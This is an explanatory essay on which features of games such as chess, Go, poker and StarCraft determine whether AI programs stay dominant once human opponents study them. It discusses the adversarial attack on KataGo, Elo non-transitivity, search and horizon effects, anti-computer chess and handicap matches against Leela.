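# Which features of a game predict whether AI dominance survives human counter-strategy

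## Winning a match and staying unbeaten

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go, poker, the board game Stratego and several real-time video games, but how well humans did afterwards varies widely by game. In chess, the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. Go looked similar for some years, but in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional. He targeted a weakness that another computer program had found, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Either chess engines have some protection that KataGo lacked, or the difference comes from the games themselves.

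### Three claims that often pass for one

Dominance means winning a clear majority of games against the best human players under stated conditions. Saying that an AI dominates a game can mean any of three things, depending on how much the human players know about the machine.

First-match dominance is a win in the first serious contest, against players who have seen little of the program. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997. Kasparov had no access to its recent games, and IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the machine, so nobody found out how it would have done once he knew it well. Short matches are also noisy. If two equal players play five games without draws, a given player has a 6 in 32 chance, about 19%, of winning at least four. A 4–1 score, like that of the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is on its own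 modest evidence that the winner is stronger.

Average dominance is a high win rate over many games against strong players who play as they usually do. Evidence for it is normally plentiful, since programs can play thousands of games online or against each other.

Adapted-opponent dominance is the hardest to establish. The AI has to keep winning against people who have changed their play after studying it or playing it repeatedly. These players look for a counter-strategy, a way of playing that beats this particular opponent, whether or not it is good play in general.

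KataGo shows how much the last two claims can differ. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the research behind Pelrine's wins, reports that Pelrine even beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would win virtually every game against anyone. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a head start himself to beat KataGo. He won a three-game match 2–1 in July 2026, but he began with a two-stone handicap and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Two stones are worth about 17 points, and the organizers also stopped KataGo from computing while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Even so, most observers had expected Shin to lose.

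Shin, the best Go player alive, beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, but an amateur can beat it while giving it nine stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, overlooking Pelrine's earlier win. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more safely calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a handicap. Shin's win does not change KataGo's average dominance in even games, but Pelrine's shows that KataGo does not dominate opponents who adapt to it. Ordinary victories over professionals cannot restore that dominance.

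### Games, policies and search

Most of these games are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains whatever the other loses, so the players have no reason to cooperate. A team game such as Dota 2 roughly fits if each team counts as one player. Six-player poker does not fit, and some theorems that hold for two players fail there.

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. Poker, Stratego and StarCraft have hidden information, such as private cards, the ranks of an opponent's pieces, or unscouted parts of the map. A chess player can safely make the best move in a position every time it comes up, but a poker player who bets only with strong hands soon finds that everybody folds. Good poker players therefore have to mix their actions at random.

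A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each move in each situation. A value estimate is a number that represents how well a player can expect to do from a given position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi that gets both from one network. The network takes a position s and outputs a pair (p, v), where p lists a probability for each move and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

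The network alone can play by picking a move from p. AlphaZero also uses test-time search, which takes more computation because it works through possible continuations before each move. Its search method, Monte-Carlo tree search, simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step it favors moves that have seldom been tried in earlier simulations, that have a high probability in p, and that have led to positions with a high v. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the running average for every move along that line. In match play, AlphaZero then makes the move tried most often in the simulations. For Go programs, search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions examined per move.

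AlphaZero learned by self-play, that is, from games against itself. It started with random parameters and knew only the rules. The search chose the moves for both sides, and training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game and π is the list of proportions in which the search tried each move. The first term pulls the value estimate toward what really happened. The second pulls the policy toward the choices that the search made after looking ahead. A better network makes the next round of searches better, and so on, through 44 million games in the case of chess. In all those games the network never met an opponent with a different style from its own, except for the variety that some added randomness supplied.

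### What a rating measures

The standard summary of average strength is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

Silver and colleagues staged a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then a champion chess engine. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, scoring 64 out of 100. Setting d = 100 gives 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.562 and E = 1/1.562 ≈ 0.64, so this unbeaten run corresponds to a rating lead of just 100 points. Silver and colleagues note that draws at the top level compress the rating scale. A player with a modest rating lead can therefore go unbeaten against one opponent.

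The more serious limitation is that each player gets a single rating. If A is rated above B and B above C, the formula makes A the favorite against C. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level they estimate to be well beyond the best humans. By the formula, that score puts the attacker more than 600 points above KataGo. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. These results are non-transitive, meaning that they form a cycle, so no three ratings can fit them.

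Let u(A, B) be the average payoff to policy A when it plays policy B. A's average strength is the mean of u(A, B) over the opponents it meets. Against an opponent who has adapted to A, the relevant quantity is instead A's payoff against its best response, the strategy B that scores highest against A. In a zero-sum game, this is the B that makes u(A, B) as low as possible. Suppose a program beats every style of play except one, and one opponent in a thousand uses that style. The program wins 99.9% of its games. Once players hear about the exception, they all switch to it, and the same program loses every game.

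This reasoning assumes that A does not change. A frozen system is an AI whose parameters stay the same while opponents play against it, so they can study it as a fixed target. IBM's team modified Deep Blue between games in 1997. By contrast, the chess program Deep Fritz had its code frozen before its 2002 match against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had a copy to practice against for months beforehand.

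Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute an exact best response to a Go program. A successful attack shows that a program is at least that vulnerable, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the program is safe. KataGo appeared in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals practised against it for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses until they trained a program to look for them. How much an unbeaten record shows therefore depends on how hard people have tried to beat the program.

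### Three families of system

Stockfish, AlphaZero and KataGo play perfect-information games by searching through possible positions. The 2016 version of Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions per second and scored them with a hand-built formula, while AlphaZero examined 80,000 per second and relied on its network to pick the promising ones. Both get a good part of their playing strength from computation done during the game.

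Because poker players can't see each other's cards, designers of poker bots try to approximate a Nash equilibrium rather than find the best move. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The classic method is counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself many times, tracks how much better the other actions at each decision would have done, and shifts probability toward those that would have done better. In two-player zero-sum games, its average strategy over the whole run approaches an equilibrium. Some of the strongest poker bots also search during play.

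Programs for real-time games usually rely on learned policies that act without search. Examples include AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2. The network receives what the player can currently observe and returns an action, several times a second. Search is difficult because there is little time to examine how the game might continue, and the program would have to guess at everything the opponent is hiding. All the foresight therefore has to be trained into the network before the game begins.

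The families overlap. Stratego, for example, is turn-based and gives players time to think, but DeepMind's program played it using a learned policy trained to approach an equilibrium.

### Four explanations that could turn out false

The simplest explanation for lasting dominance is search. A program that looks ahead can detect during the game that a natural-looking move loses, even if nothing like the position came up in training. If search is what protects an AI, more of it should make a known exploit stop working, and systems that search should hold out better than systems that don't. But more search may not remove an exploit, because the search uses the network to choose which lines to examine and to score the positions where they end. An error in the network's judgment that persists along a whole line can therefore survive extensive search. The KataGo attack won less often as KataGo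 searched more, which is evidence that search helps against an exploit but not that it removes it.

If a program plays an exact equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, game theory guarantees that no opponent can do better than break even against it on average, taking both seats equally often, however long they study it. Professionals who play an equilibrium-style bot for weeks should therefore not improve their results beyond chance and whatever small error remains in the bot's strategy. A steady upward trend in their winnings would count against this prediction. The guarantee must also hold for the actual program. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues note that this might have led one to expect Go programs to be robust.

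Whether an AI stays dominant may depend on coverage, meaning how much of what an opponent might do was represented in its training. Self-play tends to find and repair weaknesses that are easy to stumble on, but leaves those that lie far from the program's own style of play. If this is right, successful counter-strategies should look strange, and training against a wide range of hostile opponents should protect an AI even from attacks that none of them used. It would count against this explanation if a broadly trained AI lost to a new attack as easily as a narrowly trained one, or if people regularly won with ordinary moves that the AI had met millions of times. Researchers have to measure coverage before a defeat, because afterwards anyone can say that the winning strategy must have been missing from the training data.

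The last explanation attributes lasting dominance mainly to updates after deployment. As opponents learn, a frozen system should lose more often, while one whose developers retrain it after each defeat should recover. Updating would prove unnecessary if a frozen system stayed unbeaten through years of determined study, and insufficient if a system kept losing after every repair. An update also has to do more than stop the attack that prompted it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attack that won 65% of its games against a KataGo version already retrained to resist such play. Stronger evidence for updating would be that each exploit is harder to find than the last, until finding another is beyond human players, or even computers.

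Comparing games cannot easily show which features matter, because the features occur together. Real-time policies lack search partly because their games leave no time for it, and poker bots aim at equilibrium because cards are hidden. A loss in StarCraft might be due to the missing search, the hidden map or the pace. Chess engines and KataGo are easier to compare because both use search, play games of perfect information and lack an equilibrium guarantee. The presence or absence of those three features therefore cannot explain the difference in their records. Experiments that change one feature within the same game isolate its effect better, such as running the same Go network against the same attacker at 4,096 visits and then at ten million.

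## Properties of the game that leave room for counter-strategies

How much an opponent can gain by studying a program depends partly on the rules of the game. Some games have a best strategy that a player could announce in advance without giving up any advantage. In others, anyone who can predict a player's next move can beat that player.

### Games with and without secrets

Chess and Go belong to the first kind because of backward induction, a procedure that starts from the end of the game and works back. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move wins at once. With three left, the player to move loses, because either choice leaves the opponent one or two. With four or five, the player to move wins by leaving three, and with six they lose again. So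 the first player can win by taking one counter and then always leaving a multiple of three, even if the opponent knows the plan in advance.

The same procedure works for every finite game of perfect information. Opponents would gain nothing by studying a chess program that had the full solution. But *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of the tree of possible games at about 10^128 for chess, 10^150 for xiangqi (Chinese chess) and 10^360 for Go, so nobody can run the calculation. Perfect information guarantees that a safe strategy exists and needs no concealment, but any particular program may not have found it.

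Rock-paper-scissors is different because both players move at once. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds and loses 25%, gaining an average of a quarter of a point per round. Only a player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited. Games with hidden cards require the same kind of random mixing. In both kinds of game, people who play a bot often enough should be able to exploit its habits, unless it mixes its actions in nearly the right proportions. The bot can also exploit theirs, because people are bad at being random.

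### Equal ratings with a cycle behind them

Rock-paper-scissors is also the simplest non-transitive game. Most games combine cycles like this one with real differences in skill. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to separate the two in a table of match results. Let p_ij be the probability that player i beats player j, and convert it to log-odds:

a_ij = ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij))

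An even match gives 0, and swapping the players flips the sign. Player i's rating r_i is the average of a_ij over everyone in the table, with i's match against itself counting as 0. Every entry then splits into two parts:

a_ij = (r_i − r_j) + c_ij

The difference r_i − r_j is the part that ratings can explain. The remainder c_ij is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for each player, so any advantage over one opponent comes with a disadvantage against others. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that the same split exists for any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options, even when the players are neural networks drawn from an infinite set.

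Here is a table for four imaginary programs, with each row giving that program's chance of winning.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 75% | 25% | 90% |
| B | 25% | – | 75% | 90% |
| C | 75% | 25% | – | 90% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | – |

A's log-odds against itself, B, C and D are 0, +1.10, −1.10 and +2.20, which average 0.55. B and C have the same average, and D has −1.65. The gap of 2.20 between D and the rest is about 382 Elo points, and it correctly predicts that D loses 90% of its games. But A, B and C have equal ratings, so the formula predicts even matches among them, when one side actually wins 75% of the time in each pairing. Anyone who must play against A and knows about the cycle will choose C, which has the same rating as A but beats it 75% of the time.

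Those ratings are equal only under some schedules. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever no set of ratings fits the table exactly, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose that A and C each play only B. A settles about 191 points above B, and B about 191 points above C. The resulting 382-point gap implies that A would beat C 90% of the time, although A would actually lose three times out of four.

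Such cycles occur among real programs. In the 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues compare Zen, a Go program, with two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Adding two numbers per program to describe its style made all three predictions correct. Go has no hidden information, so imperfect players can form cycles without it.

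A cycle can also go unnoticed because one of its members has never played. Someone who had only seen rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move. Balduzzi and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that, without further assumptions about the game, results from a finite group of players can't rule out a cycle that includes a player outside the group.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that in the games people like to play, cycles, in which strategies beat each other in a circle, are more common at some levels of skill than at others. If they were equally common at every level, no amount of improvement would make a program safe. The researchers expect that a figure with every possible strategy placed at a height matching its overall strength, and drawn wider where more strategies form cycles,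 would look like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to be so bad that everybody beats you. In the middle there are many styles, each good against some and poor against others. Near the top the variety shrinks, and results depend mostly on skill. A strong enough program should therefore face few counter-strategies.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle is wide by constructing cycles. Early in most games, players can make choices that don't yet settle the result. A strategy can use those moves as a code to send an identity number and read the opponent's number in the same way. It then consults a prearranged table of who should beat whom, and either plays to win or loses on purpose. If n bits of code fit into the game, any pattern of wins and losses is possible among 2^n strategies. Tic-tac-toe has room for 5.58 bits, or 47 strategies.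 Go has room for at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are contrived, and their deliberate losses make them weak. The proof doesn't cover the narrow top, which is the part that matters for AI dominance.

Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games empirically. Eight were small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each of these, they generated about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. Some of the agents tried to lose. They then played all the agents against each other. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used results among 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar.

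They then sorted the agents into layers by computing an equilibrium among all of them, removing the agents it used, and repeating this on the rest. A layer with one agent means a single style is best at that level, while a large layer means many styles counter one another. In all nine games, the layers were largest at intermediate strength and shrank toward the top. A separate calculation for tic-tac-toe, which didn't rely on sampled agents, agreed with this pattern, since the guaranteed length of cycles fell quickly as the players looked further ahead.

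Two games that theorists invented, Blotto and Kuhn poker, did not fit the pattern. In Blotto, each player secretly divides a fixed number of units among several fields and tries to outnumber the other on as many as possible. Its layers kept growing all the way up. Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, seemed to behave the same way. Both games involve hidden information, and the analysis treated each fixed plan as a separate strategy. Every fixed Blotto plan loses to some other plan, so only a random mixture is safe. This suggests that a poker bot has to randomize well, because it can't get past the cycles just by becoming stronger, as a chess engine might.

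All these agents were programs, and people may play differently. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games from two online chess servers, sampling 120,000 games a month from the larger one, Lichess. They treated each band of Elo ratings as one strategy and counted the cycles among bands. Cycles were most common between 1300 and 1700, where most of the players were. The researchers suggest people get stuck at this level because they have to learn to deal with so many styles.

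But the method is rather crude. Each rating band averages over thousands of players with different styles, which can hide cycles among them. And where the sample had no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues used the score that Elo ratings predict, which can never produce a cycle. These gaps are most likely among the very strong and the very weak, where there are few players, so the predicted scores could explain some of the narrowing at both ends. Li and colleagues found a similar shape in xiangqi with the same method, but they had only about 10,000 games, so this problem is probably worse there.

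Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive versions of a self-trained xiangqi program, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pair. With 100 games the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the 54% result is hard to tell from an even match, and the cycle may not be real.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) provides better evidence about strong humans because it compares individual players and includes only pairs who have met many times. Among elite Lichess players with more than 80 games per pair, the main pattern was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournament players did not fit a single ranking as neatly, even with more than 200 games per pair. This supports a narrow top for chess and a somewhat wider one for StarCraft. However, the method picks out only the largest pattern in the data, so smaller cycles could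 still exist.

Nobody in this work was trying to exploit a particular strong player. The board-game agents were ordinary programs that searched to varying depths, and the human players wanted to beat other humans. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that their StarCraft figure describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself. These samples would therefore be unlikely to include a strategy that loses to nearly everyone but beats one excellent program, such as the one used by the program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. If Go is a spinning top, either the top is wider than the samples suggested or KataGo sits lower on it than its rating implies.

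### Time, players, rules, size and draws

The major games also differ in more mundane ways that could affect how long an AI stays ahead.

| Game | What is hidden | Usual time per decision | Draws between strong players | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | nothing | minutes | common | rare |
| Go | nothing | minutes | almost none | rare |
| Poker | private cards | seconds | not applicable (players win chips) | rare |
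| Stratego | ranks of pieces | seconds to minutes | possible | rare |
| StarCraft II | unscouted map | fractions of a second | rare | regular |
| Dota 2 | unscouted map | fractions of a second | none | regular |

**Time per decision.** A fast game favors the machine in a first match because human attention and reflexes are limited. But the program usually has to play without search, while its opponents can plan between games. In fast games, AI should therefore win early, and humans should recover once someone finds a plan simple enough to carry out at speed. In slow games, people have time to improvise, but a program that searches also has time to check an unfamiliar plan before it responds.

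**Number of players.** With three or more players, someone who plays an exact equilibrium strategy can still lose on average. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one dollar. If all three choose at random, everyone breaks even on average, and nobody can do better by changing alone. But if two of them agree always to choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of one dollar a round. Equilibria are also much harder to find with more than two players. Bertrand and colleagues note that the general problem then belongs to a class that computer scientists consider intractable. An AI at a table of six should be more vulnerable than one playing a single opponent, at least if the other players can coordinate, which tournament rules usually forbid.

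**Rule changes.** The developers of StarCraft II and Dota 2 regularly adjust the strength of units and characters. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is common for one style to counter another in team battle games, the genre of Dota 2. An update can change which styles counter which, making some human counter-strategies and part of the AI's training obsolete. Regular updates should therefore shorten the dominance of an AI that is no longer being trained, because people can relearn by playing. Fixed rules keep the AI's training relevant, but they also let opponents exploit a weakness indefinitely once they find it.

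**Number of possible actions.** In xiangqi a player typically has 30 to 80 legal moves. In the proof by Czarnecki and colleagues, a choice among k moves adds at most log₂ k bits of code, so more options and longer games allow more cycles. They also reduce the share of possible opponent play that training reaches. By this reasoning, Go should leave more room for counter-strategies than chess, which agrees with the record. But chess is also far too big for any program to cover more than a tiny fraction of it, so size alone can't explain why chess engines have held up.

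If two programs had equally serious flaws, the one playing the game with more frequent draws should lose less often. In a level chess position, a mistake loses the game only if it is serious enough to turn a draw into a loss. Go's scoring usually includes a half-point that rules out ties, so any error that changes the winner turns a win into a loss. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) points out that the chance of a draw in correspondence chess depends on the players' strength, which standard rating systems fail to capture. A fair comparison between chess and Go would therefore count how often well-prepared opponents draw against the engine as well as how often they win.

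However, the drawishness of chess protects engines only from small errors. If the best engines were prone to collapses like the one that lets an amateur defeat KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start, people could still beat them.

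## Chess engines and the protection given by search

Nobody has found a weakness as serious as KataGo's in any chess engine. The usual explanation is search, which is partly right, but engines make some errors that no practical amount of search removes.

### How looking ahead corrects a mistake

Classical engines such as Deep Blue and Stockfish use minimax search. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, then works backward, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

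Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search stops there. Scores are in pawns, and positive numbers favor White.

| White's move | Score right after the move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a knight | 0 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Take a pawn with the queen | +1 | −8 | (+1) | (+2) | −8 |
| Push a pawn | 0 | +1 | −1 | (0) | −1 |

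A program that scored only the position after its own move would take the pawn. Looking one step further shows that Black can trap the queen, so White develops the knight instead.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. The program examines the knight move first and finds that White can count on a score of at least 0. It then tries the queen move, and the first reply scores −8. Black can hold White to −8 or worse, so the queen move can't beat the knight move and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to the pawn push doesn't rule it out, but the second does, so the program skips the third. It never computes the scores in brackets. Deeper in the tree, the program applies the same reasoning to Black, using a second bound for the score Black can count on.

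Here alpha-beta skips three of the nine positions, and the saving grows quickly with depth. With 30 legal moves per turn, a full search four moves ahead (two by each side) scores 810,000 positions. Alpha-beta scores only 1,799 if it always happens to examine the best move first.

Now suppose that after the knight move and Black's second reply, Black can win a rook two moves later. The true value of the knight move is then about −5, and White should have pushed the pawn. The search above would miss this because the loss lies beyond its depth. This is called the horizon effect. Because of it, Deep Blue spoiled a good position and lost a 1993 rapid game to the Danish player Svend Hamann. JBNielsen, in *24 February 1993*, reports that a few more seconds of computation would have avoided the bad moves.

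Engines reduce the horizon problem by searching further when captures or checks are pending. According to Silver and colleagues, Stockfish's raw evaluation was considered accurate only for quiet positions. Programmers have removed the problem altogether for endings with very few pieces by working backward from the final positions and storing every result in a tablebase. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that with more pieces on the board, engines mostly can't guarantee that their moves are right.

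### Anti-computer chess

Human players learned to exploit the horizon effect by playing "anti-computer" chess. They kept the position closed, with the pawns locked together, and prepared an attack so slowly that the engine would detect it too late. Short traps were useless because engines calculate short sequences best.

Garry Kasparov tried a version of this against Deep Blue in 1997. In one game he chose the rare Mieses Opening so that the machine couldn't rely on its library of prepared moves. It didn't help much, and Kasparov later wrote that he had also been playing "anti-Kasparov chess". He may also have prepared for the wrong machine. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) speculates that he based his view of computers on practice with Fritz, a program that was greedy for pawns and evaluated positions less well than some of its rivals.

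Vladimir Kramnik did better against Deep Fritz in 2002, winning two games, losing two and drawing the match 4–4. In 2006 he lost 4–2 to a newer version without winning a game. One of his two losses came from overlooking a checkmate on the next move, so the score makes the gap look wider than it was. But anti-computer play requires the human to avoid such blunders for the whole game.

The most striking success came later, in a three-minute game in 2008. Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, then the top engine, and twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. SamCopeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Rybka then pressed too hard to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies when neither side has captured anything or moved a pawn for fifty moves. Rybka's evaluation counted its extra material as an advantage, so it rated weakening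 its own position above accepting a draw. Looking ahead probably made Rybka's play worse here, because the search favored moves that preserved an advantage that didn't exist.

Nakamura seems to have had a repeatable method for drawing against an engine. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) relays a reader's account of him drawing game after game while a piece or two behind. The engine was rated 3600 and he was rated 3300, so he gained rating points with every draw.

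By 2014 the trick was no longer reliable. Nakamura, this time with Rybka advising him, closed the position against Stockfish and apparently waited for it to overreach. According to *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, Nakamura himself eventually opened the position at move 115, on Rybka's advice. This left holes around his king, and he resigned at move 147.

That is only one game. Stockfish still used a hand-built evaluation formula in 2014 and didn't adopt a neural network until 2020, so neural networks can't explain why people had already stopped winning. Faster computers and better pruning had let engines search further ahead than most plans a person could carry out. Programmers had also been improving the formulas, so the history doesn't show how much search contributed.

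### Blind spots that search does not remove

A fortress is a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break into, however much extra material it has. Humans often recognize one by seeing that nothing can get through. An engine may search millions of lines and still be well ahead on material at the end of each.

Deep search can fail to correct an error that a better evaluation avoids. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, drew against Stockfish by building a fortress in a lost position. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored itself seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, though a score that high normally means a win more than 99% of the time. A neural network that Monroe and Chalmers trained gave a draw a 76% probability without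 any search, and it picked the only move that held the draw.

Puzzle composers have built stranger positions. In one published by the Penrose Institute in 2017, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but White can draw by moving the king around on light squares, because all three bishops move on dark ones. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested a quickly trained version of AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar puzzles. With a million simulations per position, it solved 3.64% of them. In one position, search corrected the network's prediction from a win to a draw. In the Penrose position, search changed the prediction from a win to a loss, although the position is a draw.

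The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and its success rate rose to 96%. When they trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others from the same set, it solved 88%, but when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, its success rate was only 12%. This is good evidence for the coverage explanation, because the program could learn these positions once it had played them, but self-play from the normal starting position had hardly ever produced them.

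Other errors occur without an unusual setup. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared engines' scores for logically equivalent positions and found cases where Leela scored such positions differently.

None of this gives a human player an easy way to win. To exploit a blind spot, the player has to reach it from the starting position without losing, while the engine chooses every second move. Black could get three dark-squared bishops only by promoting two pawns to bishops, which hardly anyone would do in a real game. Fortresses do come up, but they usually only give the weaker side a draw. To win, the player needs a position that the engine evaluates as safe when it is actually losing. KataGo has this kind of weakness, and an amateur can deliberately reach such positions.

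Stockfish has made that kind of error too. In another game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela trapped one of Stockfish's rooks, and Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later, even though it had searched hundreds of millions of positions. Stockfish lost the game, but its opponent was also a superhuman engine.

### Chess without search

Removing search is the most direct way to find out what it contributes. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to imitate Stockfish's judgments. They had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, at 50 milliseconds per move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicts these winning chances for each legal move and plays the move with the highest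 estimate.

In blitz games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the network time to spoil a win. The human and program ratings may not be comparable, since the two groups seldom play each other. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely. Only the third reason would suggest a weakness that a well-prepared opponent could exploit, and the data don't show which of the three explain the gap.

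Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs, in which some networks played both with and without search. This makes the effect of search easier to isolate.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Even this small amount of search adds 440 to 693 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the version with search should score 93% to 98% against the version without. An early version of Leela showed the same dependence on search in a match against the grandmaster Andrew Tang. It moved almost instantly and still won easily, conceding 4 of 44 points, but Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* estimates that a quarter of a second of search would have prevented one of its blunders.

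Search-free networks have since improved. Monroe and Chalmers's network rated 2347 using its policy alone, with about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' model. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers tested it mainly on 85,000 checkmate puzzles, and it also won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100. *CHSM8* (October 2026) rated several of the strongest recent search-free models at 2230 to 2580, measured against a weakened Stockfish. It also reports that another model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from search but took 30 times as long per move.

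These figures measure average strength and don't show whether people who practiced against a search-free network would learn to beat it. Ruoss and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because their program plays deterministically. They added randomness to its first five moves so that nobody could win by repeating an earlier game.

One known weakness is that the network receives only the current position as input, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The researchers patched the program to check whether its next move would trigger the rule, but it still can't plan to avoid being forced into a repetition. They also let Stockfish choose among the network's best moves in completely won positions, so the bot on Lichess did use some search. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same weakness with repetition in a later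 model and notes that a savvy opponent could use it to save lost games.

### What happens when the engine gives up a piece

Full-strength engines now beat people so regularly that ordinary matches are a poor measure of the gap between them. Since 2024, versions of Leela tuned for handicap play have provided a better measure, because they start the game without a knight, a rook or the queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps develop these bots, runs them on his home computers.

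| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | fast, mixed | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | fast, mixed | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 3½–4½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9½–4½ |
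| November 2025 | 17 club players and masters | rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. The difference was mainly in the machine, whose developers had replaced a standard network with one trained for handicap games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

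Thinking time greatly affects how well Leela does when it starts without a piece. Its results without a rook corresponded to a rating of 2321 in the November 2025 event, but 2909 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games, an even match would need a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if Leela starts without a knight, and a player rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook.

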